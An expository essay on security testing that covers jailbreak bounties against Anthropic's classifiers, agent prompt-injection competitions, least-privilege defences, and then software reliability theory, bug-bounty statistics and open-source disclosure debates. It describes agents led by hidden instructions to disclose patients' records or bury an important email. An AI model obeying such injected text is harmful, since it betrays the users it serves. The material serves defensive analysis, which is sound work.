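Anthropic then opened a version focused on chemical weapons to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 conversations and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people passed the first of the eight questions, so the count of participants probably leaves out anyone who didn't. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, after Anthropic had announced prizes. Anthropic judged one of their four methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

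*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor that the company went on to develop. Further tests had found two kinds of weakness in the older design, which judged questions and answers separately. The new design judges each answer together with its question. To save money, it screens all traffic with a very cheap check and sends only suspicious conversations to a full classifier.

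| System | Testers and effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 183 invited participants, about 4,700 hours | None |
| Improved version for chemical weapons | Anthropic's own 10,000 generated prompts | None, though 4.4% of prompts succeeded |
| Public version for chemical weapons | 339 members of the public, about 3,700 hours | One |
| Older design, tested again | Bounty participants, 695,000 attempts | Four |
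| Classifier that reads question and answer together | Bounty participants, 226,000 attempts | One |
| First two-stage version | Bounty participants, 569,000 attempts | None in the bounty, but other experts found some |
| Final version | Bounty participants, 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours | None |

The target changed between the invited participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak and the public's success, so the two results don't show that the public was better at finding one. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product and presumably also harder to attack. The improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more than the unguarded model. It is better to compare the public with Anthropic's own automated test, since both tested a version meant to block questions about chemical weapons. The automated test had found no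 single technique that got answers to every question, and a member of the public found one within a week.

The later rows also need some care. Cunningham and colleagues count a finding as high-risk if it answers more than five of the eight questions in sufficient detail. The first two-stage version had five such findings and the final version had one. But the final version faced fewer attempts and would have averaged only 1.7 even if it were no better, so the difference could easily be luck. The improvement over the older design, which had 13 such findings, is more convincing if the three newer systems are combined, since they had eight in about a million attempts. The final version also clearly uses less computation, about 3.5% as much as the older design.

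### Agents in open competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, has held larger competitions with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Participants had to make agents with access to simulated tools break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records.

In the first competition, from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. Several of the models' developers sponsored the competition,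 so the poor results did not come only from rivals or critics.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so developers' choices evidently make a large difference, even though attacks succeeded against every model.

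For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were still finding ways in when the competition ended. But many of these successes could be variants of one idea, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and nobody repaired the models in the meantime. The steady rise is therefore weaker evidence of an endless supply of flaws than it appears. Participants also saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers would usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

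### Clean trials and better testers

Testers attacked the final version of Anthropic's classifiers for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The upper limit on the failure rate, 3 divided by the number of clean tests, also works with hours in place of tests. The trial is therefore good evidence that similar testers, under the same rules and rewards, would need more than about 580 hours on average to find one.

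A group's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence about what other people can do than about what that group can do. Participants in the bounty made 569,000 attempts on the first two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

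OpenAI's recent models allow a rough comparison between in-house and outside testers. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For its next model, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to the model's safety document, *GPT-5.6*. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of tests up to the launch, according to the security firm Penligent.

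This does not mean the in-house search failed, because a developer repairs much of what it finds before outsiders arrive, which leaves them to find what its own methods missed. AISI also had extensive inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack. Even so, a few people with different ideas found problems that the in-house search had missed despite using 80 years of chip time.

Defences can nevertheless become much harder to defeat. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that AISI's testers used to find universal jailbreaks in minutes and later needed several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that every system tested was still vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. Work that takes specialists several hours may take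 an amateur weeks, and many amateurs would give up.

The extra time also helps because a company that runs its own service can respond after an attack. A developer that has published a model's weights can't respond in this way, because it cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded. Anthropic's public trial was easier than a real attack because Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout and gave participants an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was good enough. In normal operation, Anthropic could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate those users, and update the classifiers. A real attacker would also have to follow an answer's instructions to find out whether it was good enough.

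Anthropic does not regard the problem as solved. In late 2026 it postponed some model launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A developer can also assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and limit the damage. The rule of least privilege applies to agents as it does to gateways. Suppose that, before a recruiting agent reads any profiles, ordinary code outside the model decides which actions the agent may take. A hidden instruction in a profile may then distort a summary, but it cannot make the agent send out members' private data.

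*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a design meant to stop untrusted text from authorising an action or redirecting an approved request to another operation. Exhaustive enumeration confirmed that this limit held. A separate language model then attacked the system adaptively, with up to an insider's knowledge of it, and none of its attacks got past the limit. The rest of the design, which tries to keep the system's own model from being misled, stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks.

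The same people designed and tested this defence, and their adaptive attacker worked on only 30 scenarios, so the attacks alone prove little. The enumeration is better evidence, but like any proof, it depends on a correct specification.

Such limits also permit harmful uses of actions that the agent legitimately needs. Dziemian and colleagues built their scenarios around such actions. In one, an assistant that sorts email marks a message about an important contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. An email assistant must be able to mark messages as read, so a list of permitted actions would not have prevented this. The developer could make the user confirm each such action, but the user would then have to look at every message the assistant was supposed to sort.

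## What each additional independent examiner adds

Outside examiners can miss the same faults as the developer and as each other. Suppose a program contains 100 faults, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Any competent person who examines it for a week finds each easy fault with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.1. On average, one examiner then finds 45 easy faults and 5 hard ones, half the total.

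The 50 faults left after the first examiner are 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones. The second examiner finds 4.5 of each on average, which leaves 41, rather than the 25 that would be left if each examiner found half of the remaining faults. The tenth examiner finds only about two new faults, and about 17 of the original 100 remain. Repeated halving would have left an average of 0.1 faults after ten examiners, but reaching that level would actually take about 60 of them. If five of the faults were of a kind that nobody in this group knew to look for, those five would remain however many of these examiners were added.

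### Why separate work does not give unrelated mistakes

The examiners in this example don't see each other's work, but their results aren't statistically independent. If one examiner misses a fault, it is probably hard to find, so the next examiner will probably miss it too.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out this effect at NASA for programs instead of examiners. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. If the teams' mistakes were unrelated, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on one in a million.

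For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would get it wrong. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². On average over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. Independence predicts only the first term on the right. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

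Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because the condition affects both coins. The difference is tiny here but becomes large when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In one hypothetical case, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and the goal is a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough, but Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives 17.

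Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to people and tools that look for faults. Faults take the place of inputs, and θ is the chance that an examiner misses a given fault. In the example with 100 faults, θ is 0.1 for half of them and 0.9 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. Two independent examiners are therefore expected to both miss 0.5² + 0.16 = 0.41, or 41%, of the faults. The k/t law of testing describes a similar effect, with random tests in place of examiners and a much wider range of difficulty.

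One examiner who can demonstrate a fault is enough to establish it, however many others have missed it. Majority voting among programs lacks this advantage, because if most programmers get an input wrong, adding more programs makes the vote worse.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson supplied some in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately write the same program, which had to determine from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

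Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so that would be expected from their individual failure rates if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37 of those same tests.

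Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail.

Recruiting programmers from two universities on opposite sides of the country did not prevent shared faults. Every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and that programmer's program still shared several faults with others. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that debugging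 may remove one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. If debugging has this effect, it also matters for outside examiners, since they usually receive software that the developer has already debugged.

The experiment was limited to one problem and student programmers, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Its result is also not a reason to reject using several versions altogether, although Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that many engineers, particularly in America, cite it as one. When Knight and Leveson's programs voted in groups of three, the groups were on average ten times more reliable than single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Whether to use several versions has become a practical question again because language models have made extra versions cheap, according to The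 Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

### Examiners with different strengths

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from one population, so that an input that is hard for one tends to be hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They let teams use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that a program from each method fails on the same input is then

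E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where Cov is the covariance. It is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, two programs fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose an examiner with the opposite strengths also checks the program with 100 faults, and finds each of the 50 hard faults with probability 0.9 and each of the 50 easy ones with probability 0.1. Like the others, this examiner finds half the faults on average when working alone. But two examiners, one of each kind, will both miss any given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. It would take 17 examiners of the original kind to do better than these two.

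| Number of examiners | Faults missed if each examiner found half of what was left | Faults missed if all have the same strengths | Faults missed if half have the opposite strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 9% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 0.0006% |

It is unrealistic to expect examiners to have perfectly opposite strengths. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues suspect that negative covariance between whole programs may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They had earlier been more hopeful about fault-finding methods, because people can deliberately choose ones that catch different faults.

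Evidence for this comes from an experiment on railway signalling. Computer science students learned either to check a program by reading its code or to test it by running it. Each student then looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated signalling programs. The faults came from real signalling projects, and either method could have found any of them. The analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

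In one of the programs, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 78% of the checkers missed another. From such figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the average share of faults that pairs of students would miss. In that program, two checkers would miss 25.3% and two testers 32.9%, but one of each would miss only 17.9%. If checkers' and testers' misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have missed 21.7%. In the other program, checkers and testers did not have opposite strengths, and the mixed pair would miss 19.9%, almost exactly the figure expected under independence but still lower than the 23.5% for two checkers or the 28.2% for two testers.

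The testers did slightly worse than the checkers when working alone, so a manager who already had one checker and ranked candidates by their individual scores would have hired a second checker and missed more faults than with a tester. A method that finds very little will not help much, however unusual it is. But Littlewood and Miller showed that when several methods are equally good, it is best to spread the effort across them as evenly as possible. With five examiners and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

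This defines more exactly the difference between outsiders who contribute labour and those who contribute a new perspective. If an examiner finds the same flaws easy or hard to detect as the developer's own testers do, that examiner contributes labour, and each additional examiner of this kind finds less than the last. The students who built GRIEF, the fuzzer for inference engines, contributed a new perspective.

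Nobody knows θ for a real program. To estimate it, a developer would need to have many examiners search the same code and to know which faults they all missed. The formulas are a good guide to whom to invite next, but a developer can't use them to calculate how many faults are left.

### Finds in 35 bounty programmes

Bug bounties give some idea of what happens when many people search real systems. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, using data up to February 2016. Across these programmes, the number of rewarded finds was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many finds.

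This looks better than the examples with shared blind spots, where one examiner finds 50 faults and ten find 83. Part of the difference could be real. If a large website has thousands of rare faults, researchers will seldom find the same ones, and the total found will grow almost in proportion to the number of researchers, which would explain a power close to 1.

A power above 1 needs another explanation. Maillart and colleagues suggest that researchers attract and influence each other. But a large company with a lot of code has more faults to find and attracts more researchers, so finds would rise with the number of researchers even if they had no effect on each other. Comparing Twitter's programme with a small firm's doesn't show what would happen if the small firm recruited ten times as many people. The data also come from reward records, which seem to leave out people who searched and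 found nothing. If they do, every researcher counted must have at least one find, which pushes the power towards 1 or above.

Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's k-th find fell as k^(−1.85), so tenth finds were only about a seventieth as common as first finds. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for the argument by Brady and colleagues that testers with different habits find different faults. They conclude that researchers complement each other and that one cannot simply replace another. They therefore criticised Uber for launching a bounty in 2016 partly to recruit security staff. A company that hires its best finders may be paying for people who have already found most of what they will find there.

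Researchers may also leave a programme before they run out of ideas. Total rewards within a programme rose with each find, but not fast enough to offset the falling chance of another. Across all programmes together, the frequency of further finds fell only as k^(−1.05), so a researcher did better by moving to a new target than by staying. The steep fall within a programme therefore reflects both what researchers could find and where they chose to look.

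The number of reports a week in a typical programme fell as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. A programme ten times as old received about 40% as many reports a week, whereas the k/t law would give 10%. The comparison is loose because t in that law is the amount of testing, and nobody recorded how many hours the researchers spent testing. New researchers and new code could both slow the decline.

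In the simplest statistical model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each new bounty programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Some of the scrutiny that a new programme attracts is therefore diverted from other software.

### Outsiders and insiders in two browsers

HackerOne's records don't show what the companies' own staff found, but browsers' public bug trackers include reports from both staff and outsiders. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports.

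The outsiders' reports differed from the insiders' in every respect that Atefi and colleagues tested: the type of flaw, the part of the browser, the programming language, the severity, and whether the flaw was in a stable public release or only in a development version. In Chromium, insiders most often reported out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes outside a block of memory, while outsiders most often reported the use of a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. In Firefox, both groups reported out-of-bounds errors most often, but insiders found most flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, and outsiders in the code that represents a web page. Outsiders reported more of the most severe flaws than insiders did.

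Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounty hunters complement the developer's own team. This is probably right, but their figures cover what each group reported, which may differ from what each could have found. About 79% of external reports on Chromium concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of internal reports. Google's staff and tools may catch many flaws in development versions before most outsiders have looked at them. If the outsiders stopped, staff might turn to the stable releases and find some of the same flaws, though later. Also, with thousands of reports, even a small difference between the groups would be statistically significant.

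### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery means independently finding a vulnerability that someone else has already found. Atefi and colleagues measured it from duplicate reports, after removing repeats by the same person and Firefox reports that Mozilla had reopened under a new number. In stable releases, 8.63% of Chromium's vulnerabilities and 9.27% of Firefox's were rediscovered at least once. In development versions, the figures were 4.26% for Chromium and 12.37% for Firefox.

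Earlier estimates were broadly similar but came from much smaller samples. Ozment found 14 rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins, or 7.69% of the vulnerabilities listed. Finifter and colleagues put the rediscovery rate for Chromium at 4.6%, with a similar figure for Firefox.

A rate of 9% means that about nine in ten of these vulnerabilities were reported by only one person or team. This is good evidence that extra examiners of a browser mostly find new flaws. But the rate understates how often a second person could have found the same flaw. Rediscovery normally stops once the developer repairs the flaw, and a fifth of the vulnerabilities had patches within five days. Researchers also have little reason to report a flaw they know someone else has reported, since bounties rarely pay for duplicates, and attackers who find it don't report it.

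The rediscovery rate also depends on how many people are looking and for how long. In Chromium, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in stable releases and only 198 in development versions. Flaws in stable releases took 81 days to repair on average, compared with 12 days in development versions. Stable releases therefore had over six times as many people reporting flaws and nearly seven times as long for someone to rediscover each one, but their rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues infer that flaws in stable releases are harder to find because testers have already removed many of the easy ones.

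The chance of a second report was highest in the first few days after the original report and then fell quickly, though some flaws went months before someone else reported them. Atefi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

Many flaws can remain even when the rediscovery rate is high. In the example with 100 faults, two examiners with the same strengths each find 50, and 41 of those are the same. The second examiner finds 82% of what the first one found but only 18% of what the first one missed. A developer who used the capture-recapture method, which biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, would calculate a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 faults. This estimate is too low because the overlap consists almost entirely of easy faults.

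### What attackers exploited

Finding a flaw is more valuable if an attacker would otherwise have exploited it. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited, and compared them with outsiders' reports.

All 37 of the exploited Chromium flaws were in stable releases, compared with 79% of the outside reports, and 71% were rated high severity, compared with 45%. In Firefox, 89% of the exploited flaws were in stable releases and 63% were critical, compared with 58% and 26% of the outside reports. The exploited and reported flaws were more alike in type. Out-of-bounds memory errors were the most exploited type in both browsers, and also the most common type in outside reports on Firefox and the second most common on Chromium. But attackers exploited XPConnect, which links JavaScript to Firefox's internal code, more than any other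 Firefox component, and outsiders seldom reported flaws in it.

Atefi and colleagues warn that the samples are too small to generalise from. Much of the difference would also probably appear even if attackers and bounty hunters found exactly the same flaws. Most of the public uses stable releases, so an attacker gains little from a flaw that exists only in a development version, and attackers don't need minor flaws when a severe one is available. The catalogue of exploited flaws also includes only those that somebody noticed attackers using.

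They suggest paying bounty hunters to concentrate on the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit, and to look more at development versions. Nearly all the exploited flaws were in stable releases, but a flaw usually passes through a development version first, and someone who finds it there can keep it from reaching the public.

### From browsers to AI software

The browser results probably apply best to the parts of AI software that resemble a browser, such as the large C++ libraries that process images and arrays of numbers, where memory errors are also common. Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack fully updated products for prizes, added an AI category in 2025. One of the first finds in that category was a critical flaw in which a program kept using memory it had released, according to Trend Micro (2026). This is a form of the flaw that outsiders reported most often in Chromium.

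The 9% rediscovery rate is less likely to apply to AI software. Google and Mozilla have run bounties for many years, so the easy flaws in browsers tend to disappear early. Agent toolkits and gateways are much newer, and their easy flaws may still be there for several people to find. Two researchers reported LangChain's marker flaw a day apart, and both Lakera and SEC Consult found LiteLLM's missing permission check. But few AI projects have close to 1,297 outside reporters, and having fewer would lower the rate. A few well-known cases of rediscovery are not enough to show which effect is larger.

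Recent figures from AI bounties and contests mostly count finds and don't show how often different people found the same flaw. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported 417 rewarded finds in OpenAI's security bounty, with an average payment of about $591 over the previous three months. OpenAI's separate bounty for safety problems had paid for two reports in its first few days. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Three Results and Master of Pwn* (Childs, 2026) gives totals of 47 previously unknown vulnerabilities and $1,298,250 in prizes for that May's contest, across all kinds of target. Researchers demonstrated 24 of the vulnerabilities on the first day, when the targets included coding agents, programs for running models locally and databases for AI (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). The organisers mark an entry as a collision if it uses a flaw that was already known, so future contests could provide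 a rediscovery rate for AI software.

For the models themselves, rediscovery is hard even to define. The usual test is whether a single repair would fix both finds, and it works well enough for two crashes in an inference engine. But if two people get a model to explain how to make a poison, one through a role-play and the other through a poem, there may be no single repair that shows whether they found one flaw or two. Google left jailbreaks out of its AI bounty at launch partly for this reason. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that duplicates are hard to identify, which makes it hard to reward only the first reporter, and that the number of possible jailbreaks may be infinite.

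The rules of these programmes also determine what outsiders look for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares several companies and finds that Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but an attack that works one time in five could still do great harm in a product with millions of users, and the programme gives researchers no financial reason to report it.

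Examiners who find nothing useful also take up the developer's time, because someone has to read their reports. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes sorting through duplicates, false alarms and reports outside the programme's scope, and says that AI has made the problem much worse. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

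## Whether open code helps defenders more than attackers

A developer who publishes source code lets anyone examine it, including attackers. Cryptographers long ago accepted Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century advice to assume that the enemy already knows how a cipher works. Critics of open-source software have argued that publishing the code mainly shows attackers where to look. Anderson's 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* showed that, under the usual assumptions about testing, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

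### How the advantage cancels out

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every fault λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If λ is 5, a fault that takes 10 minutes to find with the source takes 50 minutes without it.

If each fault takes λ times longer to find without the source code, a team that tests for t hours without it achieves only as much as t/λ hours of testing with it. By the k/t law, an attacker who had the source would then find faults at a rate of k ÷ (t/λ), or λk/t. But an attacker who also lacks the source is slower by a factor of λ, so the rate falls back to k/t, the same as when both sides can read the code.

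The toy program with 70 faults shows this after 10,000 hours of testing with λ = 5.

| Testers | Attacker | Faults left | Attacker's average time to find a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the source | With the source | 33 | 2,130 hours |
| Without the source | Without the source | 39 | 2,190 hours |
| With the source | Without the source | 33 | 10,600 hours |
| Without the source | With the source | 39 | 440 hours |

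When both sides have the same access, the attacker's search takes almost the same time whether the code is open or closed. The small difference exists because the toy program's faults come in a few widely spaced bands. The developer of the closed version has six fewer faults to repair, which Anderson counts as a possible saving. But if somebody steals the closed source, the attacker's search time falls from 2,190 hours to 440.

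Anderson argues that companies selling closed software gain little from the arrangement that seems best in the table, where their own testers can read the source and attackers can't, because outside users soon do most of the testing. Suppose 50 employees test with the source and 20,000 outsiders then test without it, each for 1,000 hours. Even if λ is 100, the outsiders' work is equivalent to 200,000 hours of testing with the source, four times the employees' 50,000. The employees' access to the source has made the attacker's search only a quarter longer. The argument is weaker for a company that has few outside testers or that continuously runs automated tests on its own source.

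Anderson compares the theorem to one about auctions. Under ideal conditions, several common kinds of auction raise the same revenue, but when governments sold mobile-phone licences, small differences in the rules led to enormous differences in revenue. The auction theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions that matter. For software, the conditions are that faults are numerous and independent, that people find them at random and repair them at once, and that λ is the same for both sides.

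### Where the two sides stop being equal

Open code is probably at a disadvantage for a while after a researcher publishes a new kind of attack. Anyone can search open code for places where the attack might work, while an attacker on a closed program has to build test cases first. Maintainers of open code can search it just as quickly, but they then have to write a repair and get users to install it, which takes time. IBM typically fixed a fault in its mainframe systems the eighth time it was reported, and many customers delay updates that might break something.

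Source access also helps attackers see which code is new, and so where faults are most likely to remain. Insiders already knew which code was new, so λ isn't the same for both sides.

Faults of the same kind can help either attackers or defenders. In the early 2000s, most reported vulnerabilities in operating systems involved stack overflows, in which an input that is too long overwrites a program's working memory. Attackers benefited at first, because they could use one test program to bombard a target with unsuitable inputs. Defenders later developed compiler extensions and code-analysis tools that worked against the whole class of faults.

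Finding flaws also depends on motivation. Anderson reports that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. In the early 1990s, Sky encrypted the television channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany had no legal way to watch it, so they spent considerable energy breaking the encryption, which they could do without published source code.

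Companies may also be slow to act on what they learn. Anderson's group once gave a vendor nine months to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing internally about which department was to blame. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which would give open projects a lower k. Anderson looks for evidence of this in the vulnerabilities reported for Windows and Linux, about fifty a year each, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. This comparison is weak evidence because, under the k/t law, a product with ten times the users gets ten times the testing each year but has a tenth of the failure rate per hour, so the number of new flaws found each year is the same.

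The most serious problem for advocates of openness is that volunteers examine code unevenly. Anderson describes the argument as a Wild West story, in which bandits can gather to attack any one bank while the sheriff's men must defend them all. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and few will study the smartcard drivers in Linux as closely as a hostile government might. Needham reports in *Security and open source* that Microsoft had let many more people read its source code through its Shared Source programme, but that these readers were not the ones reporting security bugs. He ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, so he had an interest in the answer, but he argues convincingly that checking the code for a cryptographic algorithm is enjoyable, whereas checking a routine implementation of a network standard is tedious and does nothing for a researcher's career.

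### Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone

Eric Rescorla asked whether defenders gain anything by finding flaws at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagines a researcher who is the first person to discover a vulnerability. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a repair, attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners have not yet updated. Call the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a probability p that an attacker will find the flaw later. That attacker exploits it privately, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices, and then the public break-ins happen anyway. Reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost only if

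p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public break-ins cost four times as much as private ones, for example, p must be above 80%.

Rescorla estimated p by studying how old the vulnerabilities in a public database were when people found them. Even with assumptions that favoured disclosure, his fitted curve implies that about half of a product's vulnerabilities remain undiscovered after nearly three years. His data were also consistent with a supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities that wasn't shrinking at all. He argued that even if attackers would eventually find every vulnerability, harm in the future is better than the same harm now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, an attacker's discovery would have to do 12% more harm than a researcher's for disclosure to be worthwhile. He doubted that it would, because victims tend to notice widespread attacks within weeks and owners install patches slowly.

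The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of p, the probability of independent rediscovery. In an email exchange, a critic reported often seeing different people find the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) conceded that independent rediscovery needed more study. The later browser data put p at about 9% for stable releases. That is well above zero, but it would justify disclosure only if private attacks cost ten times as much as public ones. The true p is higher, because duplicate reports understate rediscovery.

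Fast updates weaken Rescorla's argument more than the rediscovery data do. If automatic updates reduce C_pub to a twentieth of C_priv, reporting is worthwhile whenever p is above 5%. Rescorla recommended better patching for this reason. Many AI gateways and inference engines still depend on an operator to install each new version, so C_pub can be large. Attackers began exploiting LiteLLM's missing permission check the day after its CVE entry appeared. But two firms had found that flaw separately, so p was evidently high too, and keeping the flaw secret would have been unwise.

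### Tests of Raymond's law

In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond argues that if his law were false, a system as complex as Linux, changed by so many people, should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. Linux did not collapse, but it could have survived for other reasons, such as a strict and talented group of core programmers.

Robert Glass, who wrote about software engineering, called Linus's law a myth. *Do many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2009) summarises his three objections. One is that adding people to the search doesn't change how deep a bug is. This misses Raymond's point that a larger crowd is more likely to include somebody to whom that particular bug is shallow. Glass also pointed to evidence that extra reviewers add little after the first three or four. That is to be expected when reviewers have the same strengths, but the evidence is less relevant to a crowd with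 different strengths. His remaining objection, that nobody had shown open-source software to be less buggy than the alternatives, was fair, though nobody had shown the opposite either.

According to the same 2009 article, Coverity, a company that sells code-analysis tools, found 38,453 bugs in 60 million lines of open-source code, or 0.64 per thousand lines. Human readers had evidently left many bugs in the code, but without a figure for closed code, this doesn't show that openness failed. The article's other figure does more to weaken the case for openness. Of about 160,000 projects on SourceForge, then a popular site for open-source software, a quarter had only one person involved, counting both developers and active users. Raymond's law assumes a large enough base of testers, which these projects lacked.

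Researchers at North Carolina State University looked for the opposite effect, that too many people might harm security. Meneely and Williams (2010) extended an earlier study of Linux to the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark. For Linux, as Meneely describes in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, he took 10,454 files that programmers had changed in the 16 months before a release and counted how many different people had changed each one. He then checked which files needed a security repair in the five years after the release.

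About 3% of the files were vulnerable. Among files that nine or more developers had changed, the share was 44.4%, compared with 2.9% for the rest. However, that group had roughly 60 files and contained only 9.5% of all the vulnerable ones. The results for PHP and Wireshark showed the same trend.

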